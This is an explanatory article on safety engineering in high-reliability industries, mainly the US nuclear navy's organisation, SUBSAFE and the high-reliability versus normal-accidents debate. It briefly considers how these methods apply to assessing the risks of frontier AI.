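# Safety engineering from high-reliability industries and its use in assessing the risks of new technologies and advanced AI

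## What safety engineering is and where it came from

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding, reducing and controlling the ways a system can cause serious harm. Safety engineers work on nuclear reactors, aircraft, chemical plants, railways, medical devices and weapons, and several of these industries have run dangerous technology for decades with very few disasters. For example, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. People assessing the risks of newer technologies, including advanced AI, have begun to borrow the methods behind these safety records.

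### The basic terms

A household water heater illustrates the basic vocabulary of safety engineering. A burner heats water in a closed tank, and a thermostat turns the burner off at a chosen temperature. If the thermostat sticks with the burner on, the water can heat past its normal boiling point as the pressure rises, and the tank may eventually burst.

The overheated tank is a hazard, meaning a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. It may cause no harm, since the tank may hold, or may burst in an empty house. Risk means the possible harms of an activity, each with its likelihood and severity. For the heater, these include a scalded hand, which is fairly likely and usually minor, and an explosion, which is very unlikely and may kill. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines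 it more compactly as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Engineers often multiply the two into one figure, which is convenient but can give a frequent scald and a rare explosion the same value.

A barrier is anything that keeps a hazard from arising or stops it from causing harm, such as a water heater's thermostat. Many heaters also have a cut-off switch, which shuts the burner down at a higher temperature, and a relief valve, which lets water out when the pressure gets too high. Engineers use the term defence in depth for arranging several barriers so that more than one must fail before harm occurs. The risk that remains with these protections in place is called residual risk, and it never reaches zero for a heater in use because all the barriers could fail together. The National Academies therefore treat safety as a matter of degree and count a system as safe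 once its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, but that doesn't make it safe. A water heater with its thermostat set far too high will reliably deliver water hot enough to scald a child. A heater whose pilot light goes out every week is unreliable, but if its gas valve closes each time, the worst result is a loss of hot water.

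*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England in which a computer did exactly what it was specified to do. The computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the open air.

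No component had failed, so more reliable valves or a second computer with the same instructions would have made no difference. Leveson points out that the remedy was to require the water valve to open before the catalyst valve. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she makes the same point with the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but more dangerous in the mall. Safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so it can't be established by inspecting the parts one at a time.

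Measures that improve reliability can even make a system less safe. A stronger tank fails less often but may rupture more violently when it does. Still, reliability and safety overlap, especially when a system has no safe state to fall back on. Operators can shut down a malfunctioning reactor, but a pilot cannot switch off an airliner at 10,000 metres, so the reliability of engines and controls is a large part of aviation safety.

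### Two ways of showing that a system is safe

Deterministic analysis shows by calculation and test that a design withstands specified bad events, whatever their probability. For the water heater, the analyst would assume a stuck thermostat and a burner at full power, then show that the relief valve can release pressure faster than the burner can build it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) explains that early reactor designers used this method. They listed "credible" events, such as a loss of outside electrical power or a major break in the cooling circuit, and gave the plant the features it needed to survive each one. They left out meteor strikes, which they considered possible but not credible. The method yields clear requirements that an inspector can check. Its weakness is the list, because calling an event "credible" is a judgement about probability made without numbers,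 and an event that nobody thought to include gets no analysis.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of an accident by breaking it into a chain of simpler events. The analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a water heater's thermostat sticks once in 20 years, and that the cut-off switch and the relief valve each fail 1 in 100 times when needed. The yearly chance that all three fail and the heater bursts is then 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 200,000. This multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If hard water has disabled both the switch and the valve in 1 heater out of 1,000, the yearly chance rises to about 1 in 18,000, roughly eleven times as high. When one cause defeats several supposedly independent barriers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

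Nuclear regulators now use both approaches, but the value of PRA is disputed. Leveson objects that it leaves out accidents like the one in the English reactor, where nothing failed. She adds that in the hundreds of accident reports she has examined, virtually every system had a PRA that predicted the accident would not happen. This is a serious warning about overconfidence, but it can't settle how good the method is, because accident reports leave out the systems that had a PRA and no accident.

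### How the field grew after 1945

Leveson dates most of the rigorous safety methods to the years after the Second World War, though people had worried about industrial accidents long before. Several industries faced safety problems at about the same time. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was defending nuclear power in public, airlines had to persuade a sceptical public to fly, chemical companies were building larger plants with more lethal contents, and the armed forces were developing missiles. They faced different problems and developed different methods.

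Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy body responsible for all US naval nuclear propulsion, dates from 1948. By 2003, according to NASA (2003), it had developed 27 plant designs, installed them in 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). It made safety part of every engineer's job, and no separate department is responsible for it.

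The missile programmes took a different course. Military aviation had relied on "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating each crash, correcting the cause and carrying on. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and investigators blamed the pilots in most cases. Missile accidents could not be blamed on pilots. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missile entering service, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos, and the faults were so expensive to correct that the Air Force retired the whole system early. It responded with "system safety", an effort to find hazards by analysis before the first accident, and issued the first military specification for this in 1962. That year Bell Labs devised the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reproduces a 1963 example for a household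 water heater. In 1966 the Department of Defense made system safety compulsory on all its development contracts except those for the submarine reactor programme, which kept its own approach.

Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain a safety case. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted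 safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988.

The chemical industry developed its own technique at ICI, then a large British manufacturer. *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of the company's best-known safety adviser, credits it to Ken Gee, a production manager. In the 1960s Gee spent three days a week for four months examining every aspect of the design of a new phenol plant, and found many hazards that the designers would otherwise have missed. The method became known as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, the first published account appeared in 1974 and an international standard in 2001. Between 1968 and 1982 the rate of fatal accidents at ICI fell from 7 to 2.5 per 100 million working hours, and deaths from process hazards almost disappeared. HAZOP was one of several changes in those years,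 so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement it caused.

Aviation regulators adopted numerical targets for failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, so the regulators aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them, which limited each condition to one in a billion per flying hour. Current American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced a 1988 version and combines numerical methods with engineering judgement. The targets alone do not explain aviation's safety record. Leveson credits much of it to designs that change little from one aircraft to the next, which lets engineers learn from past accidents.

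In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. The commission partly disowned the study four years later, but specialists now regard it as the founding work of the method. From the mid-1980s, researchers turned to the organisations that run hazardous technology. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply to learn how their crews and staff avoided disaster. Their work popularised the term high-reliability organisation, meaning one that runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

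### Transformative technology and frontier AI

A transformative technology is one that changes how most people in a society live and work, though safety engineering has no official definition of the term. The National Academies name the aeroplane, the car and nuclear technology among the achievements that transformed life in the twentieth century. The early years of nuclear power show how a technology's newness affects the assessment of its risks.

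The main difficulty was the lack of operating history. In the late 1940s, the experts who advised the AEC knew so little about how reactors might fail that they relied on distance from settlements for safety. According to Bartel, their rule set the radius of the area to keep clear of settlement, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250,000-kilowatt reactor therefore needed a radius of five miles. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote government site that made plutonium, because the required areas extended past the site's borders.

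Attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident were no more successful. Wellock reports that in the mid-1960s a contractor with few data could tell the AEC only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have as many as two a year. Another estimate, based on both data and judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

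Rapid design changes make this worse, because the record of an old version becomes a poorer guide to the new one. Leveson notes that even in civil aviation, a cautious industry, accident rates rose on the first aircraft with computerised controls and cockpit displays, and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Finally, the worst outcome may be irreversible. Learning from accidents works only if society can recover from the first one, and the US military stopped using fly-fix-fly for nuclear weapons because it could not accept even one accident. These conditions are a bigger problem for methods that depend on long experience, such as failure rates and design standards, than for system safety, which began with missiles that were new, hard to test and changing fast.

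Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, so much of the operating record at any time comes from models that are no longer at the frontier. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider classical PRA a poor fit for such systems unless analysts adapt it heavily. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail in advance, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, has an internal logic that its makers cannot readily inspect, and may fail in ways that hide the error. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the quantitative methods to work poorly, but they argue that the older routine of identifying hazards, reducing risks and recording the remaining risks can still be used.

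Anyone who assesses a technology of this kind, or checks someone else's assessment, has several tasks. The work needs an organisation that can do it well, and someone has to judge whether the habits of an organisation with a good record can be copied elsewhere. The assessor then looks for hazards and estimates how probable they are, which is difficult when no accident has happened yet. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must then argue that the system meets that level, and independent reviewers must test that argument. After that, the assessor has to tell decision makers what is and is not known, and work out which of the older methods still hold for advanced AI.

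## Organising for safety: how the nuclear navy does it

Naval Reactors reports that no US Navy reactor has ever had an accident. The fullest public account of how the organisation works comes from a NASA comparison of submarine and space-flight safety, which began in 2002 and resumed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. NASA's team met Naval Reactors engineers, sat in on a training session and described the organisation's procedures in detail. A senior Naval Reactors official checked and signed the description. The account is therefore a good guide to the rules, but it has few figures on how often people follow them.

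### One organisation from design to disposal

In civilian nuclear power, one company may design a reactor and another run it, while a government agency regulates both. Naval Reactors does most of these jobs itself. Its official handbook, Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), lists its legal duties as research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance, disposal, and crew selection and training. Contractors and shipyards do much of the physical work, but headquarters makes all the major technical decisions. Its engineers can't pass a difficult problem to another organisation. Managers expect them to take responsibility for each solution for the rest of their careers, which discourages repairs that will last only a few years.

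The director is an admiral who serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US armed forces. Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for more than 33 years. In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 staff, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 people worked in field offices at laboratories and shipyards. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, with generally no more than two technical levels below them. The section heads' duties overlap on purpose. A faulty pump concerns the section for that type of component, the section for the fluid system it serves and the officer responsible for the ship, so at least three people examine the fault from different perspectives.

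Bad news can reach the director directly. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors speak privately with him at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships in service write to him every three months. All the managers, including the one who handles public communications, have technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

The contracts are also unusual. Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, do most of the design work, and they do only work related to naval reactors. The companies that run them receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they have one less reason to hurry but also less reason to save money. The 30 to 35 critical suppliers of parts mostly work for a fixed price. Suppliers paid this way keep whatever they save, so they are more tempted to cut corners. Naval Reactors sends hand-picked government inspectors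 to watch the important manufacturing steps.

### Personal responsibility and a safety section without a veto

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme. Williams (2026) recounts in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Rickover shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair to see who stayed composed while sliding forward. Rickover also detested answers meant to please him, according to Williams, a former submarine officer who now heads the agency that oversees the programme for the Department of Energy. The interviews continue, and Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that as director he personally sees hundreds of officer candidates. How much the interviews contribute to safety is hard to know, because the people who fail them never run a naval reactor.

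Officers who pass spend 24 weeks in the classroom and 24 weeks at a working reactor before they join a ship, where they must qualify again. Most operators then requalify every two years. Once a year an outside board spends two or three days on each ship, testing the engineering department and watching it handle simulated emergencies. Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure works, so that they could cope when events did not match it.

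Rickover's central principle was that only an individual can be responsible for something. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he wrote. He argued that if nobody could name the person responsible for a failure, nobody had ever really been responsible. In practice, every technical decision has an author who remains answerable for it after others have approved it.

The same principle explains why Naval Reactors gives its safety section, Reactor Safety and Analysis, little formal power. The section's head manages no equipment and so has little reason to trade safety against cost. The section calculates the consequences of accidents, follows problems at civilian plants and comments on other sections' proposals. However, its opinion is one of many, and it has no veto. If it disagrees with a design section, the dispute goes to the director like any other. The managers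 fear that engineers would take less care if they thought a safety department would catch their mistakes.

The danger of this arrangement is that the safety section can lose an argument to people with ships to deliver. Field monitors give some protection because they can stop an unsafe operation on the spot, but the person who makes the final judgement on safety must also supply the Navy with reactors. There are few outside checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review new reactor designs, and congressional auditors visit occasionally. NASA's team admired the system but advised NASA to make its own safety organisations stronger and more independent.

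### How a technical decision is made

Suppose an engineer at one of the laboratories wants to fit a new type of valve in a cooling system. The example is hypothetical, but the steps are those NASA describes.

The engineer writes a recommendation, and specialists in each related discipline at the laboratory review it. They may not ask headquarters beforehand what answer it wants. If a colleague objects, the recommendation must state the objection and explain why the engineer has not followed it. Objections about reactor safety also go to the head of the laboratory. The engineer then sends the recommendation to headquarters, with a copy to the other laboratory.

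At headquarters, one engineer takes charge of the reply. The engineer collects comments, questions the laboratory, decides whether to approve the valve and writes a letter with the decision. The letter should be finished before the engineer circulates it to everyone who must agree to it. The engineer also sends copies to others who may want to know, and they can ask to be added to those who must agree. A pink copy goes to the director, who can put the letter on hold.

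Each person who must agree considers whether the valve is sound in his or her own field, and then whether the whole change makes sense. A metallurgist might accept the alloy but doubt that a crew could repair the valve at sea. The two engineers first try to settle the matter themselves, then turn to their section heads. If that fails, the metallurgist writes a dissent. The director discusses the proposal and the dissent with them, then either orders more analysis or makes a ruling. If the letter has changed substantially by then, its author must go back to the people who had already agreed. Even after the ruling, the laboratory must point out any technical objection to the instruction it receives.

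When the change affects the crew's work, a section that includes serving reactor operators must agree as well. Nobody may authorise an action by email, and a telephone conversation counts only if someone writes it down. "Nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments," Rickover said. The paperwork also lets later engineers look up why their predecessors chose a design before they alter it.

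The procedure makes it difficult to overrule an expert quietly, but it can't make anyone speak up, so managers must look for weaknesses in a proposal even when nobody has objected. Staff also study what happens when warnings fail to get through. By May 2003 more than 5,000 of them had taken a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident of 1986, in which NASA launched a space shuttle after engineers had warned about its rubber seals. NASA had no comparable course. The public account doesn't include the number of dissents or how often a director accepted one, so an outsider cannot tell how freely people disagree in practice.

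### How a minor fault is reported

Suppose a fuse blows at a training reactor on land, but the reactor remains safe. The people involved meet as soon as they can to establish what happened and how, without assigning blame. They sort the causes into four categories (procedures, material, personnel and design), and one event can have several causes. The fuse may have been old (a material cause), and the maintenance schedule may have failed to require a replacement (a procedural cause). The site corrects both and later checks that the corrections worked.

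The site also reports the event to headquarters, where engineers review the proposed remedy. The director and other sites receive copies of the report, so those sites can look for old fuses of their own. The site must still examine faults too small for a formal report, and visiting examiners later read what it wrote about them.

Naval Reactors pictures all these problems as a pyramid with a reactor accident at its peak. Ordinary deficiencies such as the fuse form the base. Above them are near misses, which management usually reviews formally. Above those are incidents, which the ship's captain or the head of the site must report in writing directly to the director. The theory is that an organisation which deals with small problems will have fewer large ones. In one course for future captains, a first instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and a second about picocuries, a unit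 a billion billion times smaller, to teach that people who worry about picocuries will not have to deal with megacuries.

In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, tested how this worked. Its auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports written at nine land-based reactors since they started up. Most described trivial events, such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training, and the sites had reviewed them thoroughly. The auditors also examined the records of 919 audits that field offices had carried out at the laboratories over three years, about six a week. After 14 months they told Congress they had found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices.

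This is the best independent evidence about the reporting system, because the auditors had free access and read the original reports. But it is 35 years old, and the event reports came from reactors on land, not ships. The auditors also could learn little from the reports about any events that people had concealed. The pyramid works only where small faults and large accidents have the same causes, so a site could replace every old fuse and still miss a design error that gives no warning.

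### Why the programme prefers calculation and testing to probabilities

Naval Reactors relies mainly on deterministic analysis and testing to find design errors. Its analysts consider many accidents in which the reactor produces too much power or the coolant removes too little heat. They take the scenarios from the programme's own experience and from guidance for civilian plants, then calculate the damage to the reactor, people and the environment. They also estimate how likely some failures are, but probabilities have a smaller role in the work.

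According to NASA, the programme's main reason is that its engineers doubt any single analytical technique can find every defect or unexpected interaction between parts. They therefore concentrate on basic engineering and have different groups analyse the same design. The military setting probably matters too. A warship's reactor must survive nearby explosions, and an analyst could not use records of past failures to estimate how often an enemy will attack.

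Large margins give some protection against bad events that the analysts left off their list. If a pipe can withstand three times the pressure of the worst listed event, it will also survive an unlisted event that is twice as severe. Naval reactors also have margins in time, since they are small, fairly simple and naturally stable, and can tolerate changes in operating conditions without immediate action by the crew. The designers also limit alarms to conditions that need a response. At the civilian Three Mile Island plant, more than 50 alarms were already active before the 1979 accident, and another 100 went off when it began.

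Designs also change slowly, which keeps past experience relevant. Engineers may depart from an existing design only if they can identify a clear benefit, so the programme's plants have much in common. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine USS Seawolf in 1957, found that pressurised water suited ships better, and has used it in every later class.

Rickover distrusted reactors that existed only on paper, and testing still takes up much of the programme's time. A new plant goes through seven stages of tests, from a visual check of the installation to a trial at sea under the director's supervision. The group that approves the test documents has a member each from the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory and the local field office, and its decisions must be unanimous. After a reactor core is retired, engineers take it apart and compare its condition with what the designers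 predicted, which is a more direct check of safety calculations than most industries make.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in 8,500 feet of water off New England during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room and sprayed electrical equipment, causing the reactor to shut down. With no propulsion and a faulty system for emptying the ballast tanks, the crew could not reach the surface. Naval Reactors does not count this as a reactor accident, but if the court was right, a shutdown that protected the reactor contributed to the loss of the ship.

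The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine hull-safety programme, two months later. According to NASA (2002), the first volume of the comparison with the Navy, SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure that the submarine can recover if water gets in. It therefore covers the pressure hull, the systems that hold or touch seawater, and the equipment that brings a flooding submarine to the surface. It leaves out fires, weapons and the reactor, which have their own rules. This narrow scope lets the Navy enforce the requirements strictly, normally with no exceptions to the top-level rules for new submarines.

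SUBSAFE also requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which is a statement of fact about a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a weld, this could be a record of the work and an X-ray of the joint, rather than the welder's assurance that it is sound. Once the Navy has certified part of a submarine, nobody may work on it without authorisation, and an independent person must check the records before the job is closed. A submarine that misses its periodic inspections may lose permission to dive.

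Auditors check both the organisations and the ships. On each ship due for certification, they choose at least three critical items, such as a valve or a place where workers cut and rewelded the hull, and trace each one back as far as they can. They ask who installed it, who inspected it, what training those people had, where the metal came from and how well it resisted cracking in tests. The auditors do not work for the managers who build the ships, and a third office, under the Navy's chief engineer, is responsible for the technical rules. The Navy therefore uses separate auditors for a submarine's hull, but a safety section without a veto for its reactor. Both sides have good records, so the choice of arrangement probably matters less than the technical knowledge and attention to detail that they share.

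Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and the start of SUBSAFE in 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more by 2026. It has in fact lost one at sea, USS Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan thought that the programme would not have prevented its loss.

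That comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats and the rate had already fallen before SUBSAFE began. From the end of the Second World War to April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would still have lost about ten more by 2026. SUBSAFE is very likely part of the reason losses have been lower, along with better designs, better training and a smaller fleet in recent decades.

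### The record and its lapses

The total in 2003 was 5,400 reactor-years, all without a reactor accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program gives more than 7,600 for December 2024, when it was operating 97 reactors. A later description of the programme, in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, gives more than 7,700. In July 2026 Williams wrote that American ships had steamed over 179 million miles on nuclear power with no reactor accident or release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Statistically, such a record gives less assurance against a future accident than one might expect.

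These figures come from the programme or its parent department, and much of the underlying information is secret, but outsiders can verify some of the environmental claims. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore since 1971. Environmental Protection Agency surveys of US harbours have agreed with the Navy's results.

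The two wrecks have also tested the reactors' design. Navy expeditions sampled the area around them several times between the 1960s and 1998. Mueller and colleagues report no sign that radioactive material had escaped from the fuel of either reactor. Sediment near the wrecks contained a little cobalt-60 from the cooling systems, with less than a tenth of the radioactivity that occurs there naturally.

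The organisation's discipline has failed several times. After a series of shipyard incidents in the mid-1980s, the Navy concluded that SUBSAFE had lost its focus on safety. The Navy created a separate audit division in 1985, began a review by senior officials in 1986 and started to rewrite the SUBSAFE manual. The Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, both in 1986, helped the Navy regain people's attention.

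Other lapses involved dishonesty. In 2007 an inspection found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records to hide it. The Navy relieved the captain and disciplined several of the crew. In February 2014 it announced an investigation into cheating at its reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors had been sharing answers to the exams for supervisors of the training reactors. That August the Navy said that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and that it was expelling at least 34 sailors.

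From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, many of them for submarine hulls. Bradken, which owned the foundry, paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the government's claims. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend money to make sure the submarines were safe.

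None of these cases led to a reactor accident or sank a ship, which suggests that the safety margins and other barriers worked. But the cases show that frequent audits, which are good at catching careless work, are much less reliable against people who know what the auditor wants to see. An auditor who traced one of the Tacoma castings back to its toughness test would have found the right document with a false number on it. The falsification came to light when a colleague noticed suspicious results. At Charleston, the cheating went undetected through years of self-assessments and outside examinations, until a sailor reported that someone had offered him the answers.

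### What the approach costs

No public figure separates the cost of safety from the cost of building reactors that are quiet, powerful and fit for war. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's share of the programme at $2.134 billion for 2026 and requests $2.394 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure comes to about $22 million for each of the 96 reactor plants the programme supports, excluding what the Navy spends on ships, crews and shipyards. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* values the contracts to run the laboratories for the Department of Energy and the Navy at about $30 billion over ten years. Houston also told the Senate that the programme faces about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for demolishing old facilities.

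The approach has been hard on people as well. Williams writes that many in the Navy and the defence industry despised Rickover, who was abrasive and had no patience with mediocre work. Because one person reads the dissents, rules on disputes and interviews the recruits, the system also depends heavily on finding a suitable successor every eight years.

The biggest drawback may be how long everything takes. The reactor plant for the new Columbia class of submarines has taken more than two decades to develop. The Navy has also considered switching its reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is harder to turn into weapons. In a 2024 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program*, its optimistic estimate was that the switch would take 20 to 30 years and cost $25 billion. The first 10 to 15 years would only establish whether the fuel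 might work. The Navy can plan that far ahead because its ships last so long. It designs a Virginia-class submarine to serve for 33 years and expects an aircraft carrier to serve for more than 50.

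## Judging whether an organisation's safety record can be copied

Before recommending the nuclear navy's habits to anyone else, an assessor needs to know whether those habits produced its good safety record. Naval reactors are also small, conservative in design and generously funded, and any of these might explain much of the record. The assessor also needs to know whether the habits would survive in an organisation with different technology and less money. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much good organisation can do. There is practical evidence about copying because NASA, the American nuclear power companies and many hospitals have tried it.

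### What the high-reliability researchers saw

The Berkeley researchers La Porte, Roberts and Rochlin chose to study the Navy's aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric because all three seemed to have far fewer accidents than would be expected from their work. The group later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. The group mostly watched people at work and talked to them.

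*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the carrier flight deck as the most extreme of the original three workplaces. Crews launch and land aircraft within a few metres of each other, refuel them with the engines running and move live bombs between them. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months, and half the officers leave each year. The ship was run less strictly by the rules than the researchers had expected. During flight operations, even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Sailors were not punished for stopping flights needlessly, and were often praised publicly when they were right. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing across departments, with little regard to rank.

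The researchers thought the constant turnover helped, though it looks like a weakness. Nearly everyone on board was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers kept questioning procedures that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. Rochlin and colleagues also saw something close to an experiment when the Navy, to save money, shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher, though they gave no count of accidents or near misses.

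In air traffic control, the group noticed that colleagues would gather behind a busy controller as extra pairs of eyes. In 1999 the organisational psychologists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed such observations into five habits. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, summarises them:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study every near miss, and treat a long spell without any as a sign that they have stopped looking.
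- **Reluctance to simplify.** The organisation keeps people with different backgrounds, who will interpret the same event differently.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the whole system is doing.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
- **Loose structure.** Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, and anyone can halt the work.

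Weick and Sutcliffe turned the list into a popular management book. The list fairly describes how some careful organisations behave, but it came from observing organisations that already had good safety records, so it can't show that adopting the habits would make another organisation safer.

### Perrow, Sagan and the case for pessimism

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people manage them. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. Perrow thought a nuclear plant has both properties. A university is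 complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

At Three Mile Island a minor fault stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor opened, as it should, and then stuck open. A light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument led them to think that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see.

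Perrow did not think that better management could solve this. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow a preset plan immediately, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. Extra safety devices also add parts, which can interact in new ways. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The Berkeley group responded with the example of the aircraft carrier, whose crew followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods and deferred to those with the most relevant expertise when the pace rose.

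The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal seemed a hard case for Perrow, since no American weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan searched the archives and found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

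An accident in Greenland illustrates Perrow's point about extra safety devices. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed near the base. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they expected to in an attack. Sagan also found that units often hid or explained away their mistakes. He judged that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

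La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never called accidents impossible, and that a near miss may show that an organisation is doing its job. The dispute is hard to settle because the officer on the runway can count as luck or as the last of several barriers, and neither theory predicts how many such events a well-run arsenal should have. Perrow's claim that an accident must come eventually is also hard to refute, because he gave no date by which it should happen.

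Leveson rejected both positions in a 2009 paper with three colleagues. She argued that the Berkeley group had treated reliability as if it were safety, although her chemical-reactor example had shown that an accident can happen without a broken part. The group had also studied systems that are less tightly coupled than they look. Air traffic control, for instance, deliberately keeps aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake, so its good record cannot refute Perrow's theory, which concerns systems without that slack. Against Perrow, she argued that accidents are not inevitable, because complexity and coupling are design choices. Engineers can often remove a dangerous interaction instead of adding another alarm to guard against it. Her argument makes the organisation responsible for design as well as daily operations, as Naval Reactors is.

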